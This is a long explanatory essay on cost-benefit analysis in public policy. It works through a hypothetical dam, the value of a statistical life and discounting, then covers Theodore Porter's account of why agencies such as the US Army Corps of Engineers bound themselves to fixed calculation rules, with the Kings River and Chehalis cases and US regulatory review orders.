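# Cost-benefit analysis in public policy: Sen on what it omits, Porter on why its numbers are trusted, and the valuation of advanced AI

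## How a cost-benefit analysis is carried out

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by valuing their effects in a common unit, usually money, and subtracting the costs from the benefits. Governments use it to decide on dams, roads, pollution limits and safety rules, and economists have lately applied it to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The US Congress has relied on it for water projects since the Flood Control Act of 1936, which approved of projects whose benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed their estimated costs (Congressional Research Service, *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, 2016).

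Cost-benefit analysis rests on the idea that something is worth doing if its benefits outweigh its costs, as the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2000) describes in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*. Sen grants that some people dispute even this, but anyone who recommended a project because it had small benefits and large costs would need to explain why.

An analyst lists the effects of a policy, predicts their size, puts a monetary value on them, discounts future effects, adds everything up, and then checks how much the result depends on the assumptions. For example, a hypothetical dam costs $100 million to build, all paid now. For 30 years, it supplies water worth $10 million a year and prevents an expected 0.2 flood deaths a year. The analyst values each death prevented at $10 million. The dam also displaces 2,000 people, whose combined loss the analyst values at $20 million.

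### Listing and predicting the effects

An effect of the dam is the difference between a forecast with the dam and a forecast without it, called the baseline. If the town downstream would have raised its flood walls in ten years anyway, the dam prevents fewer deaths than analysts would estimate from past drownings alone.

The list should include side effects, good and bad. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an undated primer for US federal agencies from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, gives the example of fuel-economy standards for light trucks, which also cut emissions from refineries but may make the trucks less safe. The list should leave out payments that only transfer money from one party to another. If farmers pay the dam's operator for water, their bills are the operator's income and the two cancel out. The same goes for any cash the government pays to the families it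 moves. The $20 million in the dam example stands for what those families lose, whether or not anyone pays them.

An analyst also has to compare the dam with alternatives, such as a lower dam, a programme to mend leaking pipes, or doing nothing. Under the primer's rule, an agency should normally pick the option with the largest net benefit, so a dam that is better than doing nothing can still be the wrong choice.

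Analysts usually state predictions as expected values, which they calculate by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If a flood bad enough to kill 20 people comes once a century on average, a dam that prevents those deaths saves an expected 0.2 lives a year, even though in most years it saves nobody.

### Pricing the effects

The standard measure of an effect's value is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Its counterpart, willingness to accept, is the least a person would take in return for bearing a loss. Economists prefer to infer both from what people do in markets. Irrigation water is fairly easy to value this way because farmers buy it.

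The loss to the displaced families is harder to value. A family that could have sold at the market price but stayed presumably values its home at more than that, so house prices are only a starting point. For things with no market, economists often use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay. The dam's $20 million works out at $10,000 a person, and nothing so far shows whether that figure is right.

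### The value of a statistical life

The $10 million attached to each expected death is a value of a statistical life, which is the money people trade for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The OECD's *Theory and methods of mortality risk valuation* works through the arithmetic. If people would pay $50 on average to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, then 100,000 people would together pay $5 million to prevent one expected death.

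Suppose that 200,000 people in the valley below the dam each see their yearly chance of drowning fall by one in a million. If each would pay $10 a year for this, together they would pay $2 million for 0.2 fewer expected deaths, or $10 million per death avoided. This figure reflects what people would pay for a very small gain in safety, not a price that anyone in the valley has put on their own life or a neighbour's.

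The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. It differs from lost earnings because it also reflects the pain and suffering people hope to escape. It does not measure a particular person's worth, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs warns agencies against reading it that way. It is also not an amount anyone would accept in exchange for dying. The figure is the same for a child and an 85-year-old, which is why some analysts prefer to count the years of life saved.

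The value of a statistical life is also a rate measured on small risks, so the evidence supports it less as it is applied to larger ones. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the US government generally uses $10 million, and quotes the economist Charles Jones reasoning that a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to avoid. The multiplication is correct, but $100,000 is more than US output per head, about $86,000, and the little extra pay a worker wants for a risk of one in 10,000 doesn't show what they would give up to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

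Much of the evidence comes from wages. Economists estimate how workers' pay varies with the risk of death on the job, holding constant factors such as education, experience, union membership and location. Suppose they find that an extra yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 goes with 2% more pay, and that the typical worker earns $50,000 a year. The premium is then $1,000 a year, which, divided by 1/10,000, comes to $10 million per expected death.

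The method is attractive because it rests on real choices, but the OECD lists several weaknesses. It covers only people of working age, and it mostly captures sudden accidents, whereas many environmental hazards kill through slow disease. It may also fail to separate the actual risk from the risk that workers perceive, or from other influences on wages. The results can vary considerably with the statistical model. An Australian study that the OECD describes produced values from 9.7 million to 34.9 million Australian dollars.

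Some critics doubt that the premium exists. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post, disputes a newspaper article's example of lumberjacks who earn an extra $1,000 a year for a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. The post follows the economist Peter Dorman in arguing that there is no evidence that workers demand higher wages before they take more dangerous jobs. If that is right, the wage figures measure something other than a trade of money for safety, perhaps workers' bargaining power.

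A second method uses purchases of safety products. If a smoke alarm costs $50 and lowers the buyer's risk of death by 1 in 200,000, then a buyer who finds it only just worth the price values risk reduction at $10 million per statistical life. The calculation assumes that buyers know the risk and weigh it sensibly. The same method can be applied to purchases of houses in healthier places, where it gives far lower values. In an American study that the OECD summarises, a 67-year-old could buy a reduction of 0.1 percentage points in yearly mortality risk for less than $3,453, which implies under $3.5 million per statistical life.

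Surveys can include people missing from wage data and state the risk exactly, but the payments are hypothetical. One survey in Kuwait produced estimates of $18 million to $32 million for the value of a statistical life, which its researchers attributed mainly to higher incomes there. Researchers and journals also leave some estimates unreported. Viscusi's *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* finds statistically significant publication bias in the literature, and much more bias among each study's preferred estimates.

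Given that spread, $10 million is best seen as a convention supported by evidence. The figure chosen can greatly affect the result of an analysis. According to the OECD, deaths make up 50% to 80% of estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

### Discounting and adding up

The dam's costs come now, and its benefits arrive over three decades. To compare them, the analyst converts each future amount into its present value, the sum today that counts as equivalent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) gives two reasons for valuing future amounts less: people prefer to consume sooner, and money invested today grows. The discount rate determines how much less an amount is worth for each year of delay. At 3%, $103 a year from now has a present value of $100.

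With B for benefits, C for costs, r for the discount rate and n for the last year of the analysis, the net present value is:

NPV = (B₀ − C₀) + (B₁ − C₁)/(1 + r) + (B₂ − C₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (Bₙ − Cₙ)/(1 + r)ⁿ

The dam's costs in year 0 are $100 million for construction and $20 million for displacement. Each of the next 30 years brings benefits of $10 million from water and $2 million from prevented deaths. All amounts are in constant prices, so the discount rate excludes inflation. The table uses 3% and 7%, the two rates that US agencies should apply according to the primer.

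| Present value, $ million | No discounting | 3% | 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 300.0 | 196.0 | 124.1 |
| Deaths prevented | 60.0 | 39.2 | 24.8 |
| Construction | −100.0 | −100.0 | −100.0 |
| Displacement | −20.0 | −20.0 | −20.0 |
| **Net present value** | **240.0** | **115.2** | **28.9** |

The dam passes at both rates, with a net value of about $115 million at 3% and about $29 million at 7%. The difference comes entirely from the discount rate. The final year's $12 million of benefits counts for $4.9 million at 3% and $1.6 million at 7%, and the higher rate has the same effect, to a lesser degree, in every earlier year.

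The choice of discount rate can turn a project's net benefit into a net loss. The Congressional Research Service looked at a floodwall and levee planned for Cedar Rapids, Iowa, with nearly all the costs in the first five years and benefits spread over 50. At 4.125% the project had a net benefit of $32.24 million, but at 7% it had a net loss of $7.32 million. A beach and dune project in New Jersey had benefits well above its costs at both rates, because it needed fresh sand throughout its life and so its costs were spread out too. The textbook chapter *Discounting Benefits and Costs in Future Time Periods* notes that analysts often can't choose the rate, because budget offices and finance ministries set it.

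### The compensation test

Some people can lose even when the total is positive. The farmers get water and the town is safer, but 2,000 people lose their homes. Economists usually justify adding these gains and losses together with the compensation test, also called the Kaldor-Hicks test after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay them.

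Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* contrasts this with a Pareto improvement, a change that actually leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. At a 3% discount rate, the dam's benefits have a present value of $235 million. The beneficiaries could pay for construction, give the displaced families $20 million and keep $115 million. If they did, and $20 million fully made up for the families' loss, the dam would be a Pareto improvement. If they kept the $20 million instead, the dam would still pass the compensation test, with the same net present value.

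### Testing the assumptions

Every number in the dam's table is a forecast or a judgement, and past forecasts for dams have been poor. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compared estimates with outcomes for 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. On average, dams cost 96% more and delivered 11% less benefit than planners had estimated. If the invented dam did as badly, it would lose about $7 million at a 3% discount rate and about $83 million at 7%.

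A minority of projects with very large overruns pulls the average up, though. *Big is Fragile* (2016) gives the same 96% average for 245 large dams, but the median overrun is only 27%, and costs more than tripled in one case out of ten. With a 27% overrun and benefits as forecast, the invented dam is still worth $88 million at a discount rate of 3%, but only about $2 million at 7%.

Flyvbjerg and Bester call such analyses "worse than worthless" because they mislead people who believe they are informed. That seems too strong a verdict on the whole method. They compared construction costs and, in most cases, first-year benefits with what planners expected, which tests the predictions but not the pricing or discounting. They also propose correcting each new estimate by the typical error in past projects of the same kind, which would be a large correction for dams.

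Agencies cannot estimate some effects. Sunstein (2024) discusses a US rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars. Some of the people at risk are small children whose own parents are driving. The standard value of a statistical life leaves out the parents' lifelong anguish, and the Department of Transportation also could not quantify how much easier parking would become. Agencies often respond with break-even analysis, working out how large an unknown benefit must be to cover a policy's cost. The primer's example is a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year. The agency may be unable to say what cleaner rivers are worth, but it can ask whether they are plausibly worth that much.

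The same technique works on a doubtful cost. If the analyst leaves the displacement figure blank, the dam breaks even at a 3% discount rate when the loss is $135 million, or about $67,600 for each person displaced. At 7%, it breaks even at $49 million, or about $24,500 each. Someone who doesn't know whether $10,000 is the right price may still have a view on whether losing a home and a village is worse than losing $24,500.

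It can also show which assumptions are worth arguing about. With the original forecasts, the dam passes at both discount rates even if the analyst puts no value on the deaths it prevents. With the 27% overrun and a 7% discount rate, it passes only if a statistical life is valued at $9.2 million or more. The primer gives $5 million to $9 million as the range agencies were then using, so the dam fails at every value in that range.

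Two competent analysts could therefore give a minister quite different totals for the same dam. Yet people expect such a number not to depend on who does the measuring, as the historian Theodore Porter remarked to Adam Florin in *The Greatest Number*, an interview about Porter's book *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter asks why anyone believes these figures and why officials so often bind themselves to produce them by rule, while Sen asks what the figures leave out. One of Sen's examples is the Narmada dam project in India. Officials approved it on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis, and its opponents also argued in terms of costs and benefits, pointing to human costs that the analysis had ignored or played down.

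## Porter's argument: fixed rules take the place of trust in officials

Porter's account of cost-benefit analysis, set out first in the essay "Objectivity as Standardization" (1992, reprinted 1994) and then in *Trust in Numbers*, rests on the difference between trusting an expert's judgment and checking that the expert followed a rule. The engineer who proposes the invented dam may know the river better than anyone. But a family whose house the reservoir would flood has little reason to take the engineer's word, and no way to inspect thirty years of experience. The family can, however, check whether the analysis used the prescribed discount rate.

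Porter argues that when experts' decisions affect powerful outsiders who distrust their judgement, the experts can protect themselves by committing to explicit rules. This limits their use of their own judgement. Outsiders may still distrust the experts but accept their figures, because anyone else who followed the rules would supposedly have arrived at the same figures. On this view, a profession's attachment to fixed calculation is a sign of weakness. Porter's colleagues describe this claim as thoroughly counterintuitive in Rounded Globe's *Ted's Numbers*.

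### Objectivity as the opposite of the personal

Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, uses "objective" to mean the opposite of personal, idiosyncratic or biased, setting aside its common use as a near-synonym for "true". A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is objective in this sense because its error is the same for everyone.

Mechanical objectivity, the strict form of objectivity, means following explicit rules that leave no room for personal judgement. Porter grants that nobody fully achieves it, since rule-following is always a matter of degree, and that accountants hide many judgements behind an appearance of routine. The rules still constrain them, because an accountant who visibly improvises will have to answer for it.

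Small groups can manage without such rules. Specialists who have worked together for years know whose measurements are careful and which results to ignore. They never write most of this down, so a stranger can't use it. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because figures calculated by public rules can persuade people who have never met the person who calculated them.

If that is right, the less secure disciplines should be the keenest on rules, and the history of statistical testing fits. Psychologists and medical researchers took up formal significance tests before physicists did. Parapsychologists were among the early users within psychology, because other scientists were so suspicious of their claims that they needed any evidence of objectivity they could get. Officials who regulated drug companies needed rules because their discretion was hard to distinguish from arbitrariness.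 Researchers wanted a single correct procedure, but the mathematicians could not agree on one. R. A. Fisher and his rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson fought over methods for years, while textbooks for psychologists taught a simplified mixture under the name of statistics.

Porter's plainest comparison is with income tax. A government could ask citizens to pay their fair share and let them decide the amount, but they would dwell on their hardships and on what they had already done for society. It could appoint "accountant-kings" to tell each household what it owed. These officials might do a better job than the tax code, but their assessments would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect favouritism. So legislatures write rules, accountants look for loopholes, and tax authorities write more rules to close them. The merit of the resulting code is that a taxpayer and an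 official who distrust each other can consult the same rules, though nobody has shown that it is the fairest or most efficient code.

Critics of technocrats, especially on the left, often say that economists have used cost-benefit analysis to take over decisions that belong to politics. Porter partly agrees, since the method lets officials contain or bypass public debate. But he argues that other people tolerate economists so close to power only because they assume that the economists add nothing of their own, so an accusation of creativity damages an analyst more than any other. Porter describes the economists' power as "grounded in a presumption of impotence".

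### Accountants, actuaries and French engineers

Porter defines an elite as people entitled to use discretion in matters of public interest. American accountants tried to become an elite in this sense and failed. In the 1920s and 1930s some of their leaders argued that figures alone never give investors enough information and often mislead them. They said accountancy was an art of interpretation, and the public would do better to rely on professional judgement than on standard categories. Federal regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in company accounts unless all firms kept them in the same way. The profession eventually created its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of share markets, from dictating everything.

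Experts know that legal accounts can mislead, so an auditor's frank opinion of a firm's soundness would often help its shareholders. The accountants gave up offering such opinions. Porter notes that they had their own reasons to keep quiet, since a favourable opinion that proved wrong could bring lawsuits.

British actuaries, who calculate what life insurers must charge and hold in reserve, resisted fixed rules more successfully. In 1853 a parliamentary committee wanted rules by which the public could tell a sound insurance company from an unsound one. *Trust in Numbers* recounts that the actuaries who testified said no table or formula would be enough, because a company's prospects depended on which lives it had insured and how it had invested, and only an experienced actuary could weigh such things. The actuaries had enough standing that Parliament left the matter largely to them.

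The state engineers of France's Corps des Ponts et Chaussées, which planned roads, bridges and canals, were even more secure. They came from the country's most selective schools and were a permanent part of its administration. They calculated a good deal, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, published a method for measuring the usefulness of public works in 1844. But they used these calculations to aid their own deliberations and had little need to turn them into a procedure that outsiders could check. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* makes the same contrast with the United States, where elected politicians and rival agencies could challenge technical experts more easily than in France or Britain.

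The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that states with a hereditary aristocracy hardly need statistics, because their rulers have grown up governing. Where people without that experience can rise to high office, he thought statistics might partly make up for its absence, but he considered them a poor substitute.

These professions differ in country, century and line of work as well as in security, so comparing them can illustrate Porter's thesis but hardly prove it. The history of the US Army Corps of Engineers is better evidence because it covers a single organisation as opposition to that organisation grew.

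### The Army engineers and their critics

Besides its military duties, the Corps builds and runs civilian dams, levees and waterways. Early in the twentieth century, others usually accepted its figures on its authority alone, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of *Trust in Numbers*. Members of the congressional committees that oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts, so they didn't check its arithmetic closely.

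The idea that public works should be worth more than they cost dates, by Porter's account, to the seventeenth century at least, but nobody made it a routine until the twentieth. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to survey the country's major river basins. *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), a National Academies report, describes some use of benefits and costs in the resulting survey reports. In 1935 Congress took up a bill to build many of the recommended projects. The bill collapsed because members added so many projects the Corps had never considered, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Congress passed the Flood Control Act, with its test of benefits against costs, a year later. The National Academies report quotes a description of the Act as a heroic effort by Congress to "control its own bad habits".

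In practice Congress could now authorise a flood-control project only if the Corps found a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one. Porter doubts that the requirement changed much at first. The money spent on Depression-era programmes mattered at least as much, because it greatly expanded water control and so drew in stronger opponents, who found they could use the Corps's own standard against it.

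Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism. Their representatives told Congress that the Corps had overstated the value of the power its dams would produce, for example by ignoring how demand rises and falls over the day. Railway companies, which competed with canals for freight, said that sheltered bureaucrats did not understand what shippers needed. They made the Corps explain how it drew its samples, forecast traffic and calculated savings over other means of transport, and what it assumed about interest rates.

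The agency's opponents won few of these battles. But an official who has explained in public how one figure was calculated will find it awkward to calculate the next one differently, and Porter credits the hostile questions with making the agency's discretion very hard to defend. In a 2020 essay, also titled *Trust in Numbers*, he writes that the engineers had always relied on political negotiation and took up the new accounting reluctantly. Under attack, they pretended that it was all a matter of calculation. Their opponents then held them to that in hearings and lawsuits, and the engineers could not go back.

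### The Kings River

The Corps had its worst trouble with other parts of the government. Officially, it handled navigation and flood control, while the Interior Department's Bureau of Reclamation built irrigation dams in the dry West. But a large dam usually serves the purposes of both agencies.

The Kings River flows out of the Sierra Nevada near Fresno, California. Farmers had irrigated from it since the 1860s, but in wet years it flooded the land downstream, as KVPR's *The Story of Pine Flat Dam* (2025) recounts. After the floods of 1937 and 1938, both agencies wanted to build a dam at a site called Pine Flat. A presidential directive, created for this case, required the choice between them to depend on the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits.

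The rule was less impersonal than it looked, because the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation measured benefits differently and reached opposite answers. The Corps submitted its survey, *Kings River and Tulare Lake, Calif*, in January 1940. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau. With Congress and the president divided, local interests joined in, and by the end of 1940, in Porter's judgement, the process was completely out of control. The open fight lasted more than a decade.

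Federal reclamation law limited the supply of project water to 160 acres per owner, and the region had much larger farms. Their owners could hope to escape the limit if the dam counted as a flood-control project. The dispute over how to measure benefits was therefore also about who would get the water and on what terms.

Congress authorised the Corps to build the dam in 1944, and the President told the Interior Department to negotiate with the farmers over what they should repay. The Bureau still thought irrigators should repay $14.2 million, while the Corps expected $12 million and the state of California $10 million. The dam opened in 1954, and the Corps still runs it, mainly for flood control, according to the Kings River Conservation District's *Pine Flat Dam Spillway Enhancement*. The acreage question was still in court in 1972. The judge in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company*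 observed that every party to the case could find support in the legislative history, because so many officials had said so much.

### The subcommittee of 1946 and its report

In April 1946 a committee of federal agencies with an interest in rivers appointed a subcommittee to find methods all the agencies could accept. Its members came from the Army, the departments of the Interior, Agriculture and Commerce, and the Federal Power Commission, which regulated electricity. They began by finding out what each agency actually did. The subcommittee met for about 60 hours on the measurement part of the study, and its staff met for another 350.

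The results appear in the Federal Inter-Agency River Basin Committee's *Proposed Practices for Economic Analysis of River Basin Projects* (1950). The staff calculated the annual charge, excluding running costs, that each agency would apply to the same hypothetical project. The last column of the table below adds an invented benefit of $4 a year for every $100 invested.

| Agency | Longest life assumed | Interest rate on federal costs | Yearly cost per $100 invested | Benefit-cost ratio if benefits are $4 a year |
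|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | Unlimited | 2% | $3.01 | 1.33 |
| Department of the Interior | 100 years | 2.5% | $3.13 | 1.28 |
| Corps of Engineers | 50 years | 3% | $4.15 | 0.96 |
| Federal Power Commission | 50 years | 2.5% | $5.65 | 0.71 |

The same project passes at two agencies and fails at the other two, although all four follow definite rules. The Power Commission's figure is high partly because the commission added an allowance for insurance and the local taxes a private owner would have paid.

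The agencies differed even more over benefits. When the Bureau of Reclamation valued irrigation, it counted part of the wages, interest and trading income that the extra crops would generate. The other agencies left these out, reasoning that the same workers and capital would have earned as much elsewhere. As the subcommittee pointed out, the Bureau was in effect assuming that they would otherwise have been idle. If the Bureau used this method at Pine Flat in 1940, irrigation would have looked like the larger part of the dam's value, which would have supported the Bureau's claim to build the dam.

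The subcommittee found that the agencies had made less progress in counting everyone's costs than in counting everyone's benefits. They generally left out resettlement and the loss of scenic or historic places. Only the Department of Agriculture put a figure on help for displaced families. The other three agencies would have left out much of the hypothetical dam's $20 million displacement cost, counting only what the government paid for land and damage.

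Under the common rules the subcommittee proposed, agencies would choose the project size with the largest net benefit, count no more than 100 years, and use an interest rate of 2.5% for federal costs and at least 4% for delayed benefits and private costs. For lives saved from floods, it suggested using the sums that state law awarded when a worker died on a construction site. In the 27 states and territories with a fixed maximum, these ranged from $3,500 to $10,950. The subcommittee knew that this was incomplete, but preferred it to giving lives no monetary value.

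A compensation award does not measure what people would pay for safety, but the figure already stood in a statute book, so nobody could accuse the Corps or the Bureau of making it up. The subcommittee's own explanation was close to Porter's thesis. It said that standards based on the interests of society as a whole would be better in theory, but that they rested on assumptions that were often impossible to verify and that it would be hard to get the results accepted. It therefore recommended customary standards wherever these were sound and reasonable.

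Still, the parent committee adopted these proposals in May 1950 only "as a basis for consideration", and the report called its principles general and left each agency to work out the details. Agencies have continued to count effects differently. According to the Waterways Journal, a Texas A&M study found that other federal bodies commonly count effects on third parties that the Corps' guidance leaves out. The study was issued jointly with the research arm of a waterways lobby, which would gain from a longer list of benefits, but the difference in the guidance is easy enough to check.

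Academic economists took up cost-benefit analysis fairly late, after engineers had already practised it, as Porter (2007) stresses in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*. Agencies increasingly hired from universities because they needed people who could apply common methods and defend them, while the Bureau of the Budget, the White House's budget office, oversaw the drafting of standards. Ideas such as the compensation test gave a theoretical justification for calculations that officials were already doing for other reasons.

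### How far distrust explains the numbers

The French engineers are the obvious difficulty for Porter's argument, because their position was as secure as any experts' and yet they calculated the benefits of bridges long before the Corps of Engineers had to. Karl Pearson, the founder of modern mathematical statistics, is another difficult case. He wanted science to discipline personal bias, but he also hoped to train a statistical elite and saw calculation as a professional art that required wide education and experience. Porter told Florin that to Pearson "there was nothing automatic about statistics".

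So security does not stop people from calculating, and Porter never quite says that it does. He remarks that distrust isn't needed to explain why accountants use numbers, because "where there is money there are bound to be numbers". Distrust instead explains why a profession ties itself to standard numbers and loses the right to interpret them. The French case is consistent with the claim in the original summary of *Trust in Numbers*, which is one of degree. In Porter's account, quantification matters most where elites are weak and private negotiation is suspect.

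The need to compare projects could also explain the fixed rules. By 1946 several agencies were spending large sums on overlapping projects, and a government that wanted to rank them would have needed common methods even if everyone involved had trusted one another. The subcommittee gave comparison between agencies as one of its main reasons. Porter's history includes this explanation too, since it gives the growth in spending a large role. The Kings River case somewhat favors distrust as the explanation, because the agencies there had every chance to settle the matter privately and could not.

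The other half of the thesis, that rules lead strangers to accept the figures, is less well supported. After the Corps explained its methods, its opponents kept objecting, and their objections were to the methods themselves. In the 2020 essay Porter describes the history as one "of ineluctable distrust" rather than of spontaneous trust, which seems more accurate. Rules helped by giving the two sides something definite to argue about, but they did not produce agreement.

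### Judgement inside the rules: the Chehalis Basin

The Cato Institute article covers nearly seventy years of such arguments about one river, the Chehalis in south-west Washington state. Its basin has about 130,000 people and floods often. In December 2007 a flood caused an estimated $166 million of damage and closed Interstate 5, the main highway of the West Coast, for five days. The article draws on its writers' advice to the local flood authority.

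The Corps had studied dams there several times. In 1944 it found that the costs would be 153% of the benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of about 0.65. Local governments asked again in 1966, but none of the new sites the Corps then considered had a ratio above 0.4, and it built no dams.

In 2009 a study for the new Chehalis Basin Flood Authority, which local governments had set up, reached a very different result. It gave two proposed dams a combined benefit-cost ratio of 2.02 over 30 years, or 3.58 with regional effects included. The person who presented it to the authority called the net benefits "incredible". The dams would have failed the cost-benefit test without a $300 million credit for sparing the state the expense of raising Interstate 5 above flood level.

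The rules allow such a credit. The subcommittee of 1946 had let agencies value a benefit at the cost of the cheapest other way of getting it, and the Corps had long done this for navigation and water supply. The credit is legitimate if the state would otherwise have raised the highway. If the state would have left the highway alone, the dams do not save $300 million, and the analyst should count only the smaller benefit of fewer closures. The 2007 closure cost the state's economy an estimated $47 million in delayed and diverted freight. The dispute is about the baseline, because analysts cannot use a rule to determine what a state legislature would have done.

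On the cost side, the study counted only building and maintaining the dams, and left out even the cost of trucking salmon around them. The contract for the next study also gave the consulting firm a financial incentive to find no "fatal flaws", and the firm found none in the first stage. The Confederated Tribes of the Chehalis Reservation had bargained the initial budget down from $480,000 to $250,000, and the firm would receive the remaining $230,000 only if the first stage had that result.

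The Cato article concludes that an analysis tends to favour a project if supporters commissioned it and to oppose it if opponents did, and that both can have respectable evidence behind them. One river can't establish how common this is, but it does show how much an analyst can change the result while following accepted procedure. A disagreement over one item moved the dams from clear failure to clear success, and a reader couldn't have detected that from the benefit-cost ratio alone.

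The choice of what to analyse also took judgement. Local groups had proposed restoring wetlands, replanting river banks and bringing back beavers. Each of these does little against a flood by itself and would probably fail a cost-benefit test. Several together might have done as much as a dam for less money, according to the Cato article, but the agencies tested projects one at a time. They had therefore excluded what may have been the better alternative before any analyst applied the rules.

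### Whether the rules changed what was built

Fixed rules apparently constrained the Army Corps of Engineers on the Chehalis River. Over several decades, people who badly wanted a dam there asked the Corps for one, and it repeatedly told them that the figures did not justify it. The Corps is in the business of building dams, so its refusals would be hard to explain if the benefit-cost test had no effect on its decisions.

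Other evidence suggests that the rules did not always constrain officials. Porter says the laws of the 1930s caused no abrupt changes. Downsizing Government's *Cutting the Army Corps of Engineers* accuses the Corps of distorting its analyses to justify dubious projects. Downsizing Government campaigns for smaller government and is not neutral, but the incentive it describes is real. The Corps got the Kings River dam because Congress preferred the Corps, not because of the figures.

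The test probably matters more now than it did then. The Congressional Research Service's *Benefit-Cost Analysis and the Discount Rate* explains that the Corps asks Congress to authorise a project if its national benefits exceed its costs. There are more projects than money, so officials must choose among those that have passed. The exact ratio then matters, and a change in the discount rate of the kind that stopped the Cedar Rapids levee can move a project down the list. A paper from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2022) says that benefit-cost analysis has driven its choice of projects since the 1980s and has contributed to undervaluing their environmental and social benefits. If so, the rules have changed what the Corps builds, sometimes for the worse.

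Nobody can say how large the test's effect was. Congress introduced it while greatly expanding the programme, so comparing the years before and after 1936 would not separate the effect of the test from that of the expansion. There is also no good record of the projects that engineers never proposed because they knew the ratio would be too low.

### Trusted figures and accurate ones

Porter explains why officials produce certain numbers and why others accept them. He sets aside the question of truth from the start, so his account leaves open whether the numbers are right. A figure that an agency adopted to fend off railway lobbyists may still be the best one available, and Porter says that modern quantitative methods are not "evil or false".

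The history gives some reason for caution about what agreement proves. If two analysts reach the same total for a dam because both followed a manual, their agreement is evidence that they read the manual correctly, but very little evidence of the dam's worth. If every agency in 1950 had valued a life at $10,950, they would have agreed without knowing whether people in the valley valued their safety at ten times as much. The average overrun of 96% on dams suggests that formal estimates can also be wrong in the same direction for a long time.

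Hostile scrutiny can also improve figures. The electricity companies were protecting their own interests when they complained about daily variation in demand, but they had a point, since a dam's power is worth more when people need it. The Corps might not have considered this difference for years if nobody had wanted to embarrass it. Opponents who can inspect a method can find its mistakes, but they will mostly look for those that hurt their own side, so the displaced family needs someone to look on its behalf.

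A man who had worked for both the Bureau and the Corps told an interviewer for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that benefit-cost analysis had become much more sophisticated since his early days. He said the answers looked better, but he questioned whether they were. This is one person's impression, but he had seen the work at both agencies.

Porter has grown more worried about the accuracy of trusted figures, but he still defends rules on moral grounds. In the interview with Florin, he imagines a welfare office where a few people decide who gets help by their own sense of who needs it. They may favour those whose suffering is close to them, and people they see as different are likely to do badly, even if nobody means any harm. Rules enforce a kind of equality, though he would let professional discretion temper them. He ends the 2020 essay by insisting that "expertise is real and precious".

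Porter worries more about what happens once people know how others will measure them. He told Florin that a fairly good indicator often performs terribly when people are rewarded for conforming to it. When Florin brought up a system in Washington, DC, that used test scores to identify weak teachers, Porter replied that teachers might be able to satisfy such a model without seriously educating anyone. In the 2020 essay he gives another example, the discovery that a government can lower its count of Covid cases by testing fewer people. His university page, *Theodore Porter*, describes a project with the working title "Funny Numbers" and mentions the "creative, self-interested deception" that undermines faith in simple facts.

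A benefit-cost ratio of one is an indicator of this sort. Everyone on the Chehalis knew which side of one they needed the ratio to fall on. Tax authorities respond to the same problem with increasingly detailed regulations. The White House eventually did the same, and from 1981 it required cost-benefit analysis of major federal regulations as well as dams.

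## Who sets the standard: US federal rules from 1981 to 2026

In February 1981 President Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12,291, which required federal agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of every major regulation. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, and Congress does not vote on it. A regulation was major if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. The agency had to describe even the costs and benefits it could not put into money, and was not to act unless the benefits to society outweighed the costs. It also could not publish the regulation until the White House had finished reviewing it, according to *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

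The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, did the reviewing. President Jimmy Carter had signed the law creating OIRA two months earlier to limit the paperwork that agencies required of the public, according to The New Republic's *The Peak of Trump's Fact-Free Vendetta Against Regulation*.

In 1993 President Bill Clinton replaced Reagan's order with Executive Order 12,866, which is still in force. Clinton kept the analysis and the review, added deadlines and disclosure requirements, and softened the test. Agencies now had to determine that the benefits "justify" the costs rather than outweigh them, and they could give weight to equity and to effects that are hard to quantify. Anyone can check by subtraction whether benefits outweigh costs once everything is in dollars, but deciding whether they justify the costs takes judgement.

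OIRA's staff of 40 to 60 read each draft and its analysis, settle disputes between agencies, and meet companies and campaigners who want to be heard. Graham and Noe (2026), who helped run the office under George W. Bush, defend this arrangement in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*. They argue that an agency with a single mission can overlook the harm it does elsewhere, and that a central office is better placed to notice. They calculate that making one $1 billion regulation 10% better would repay OIRA's yearly budget of under $10 million ten times over.

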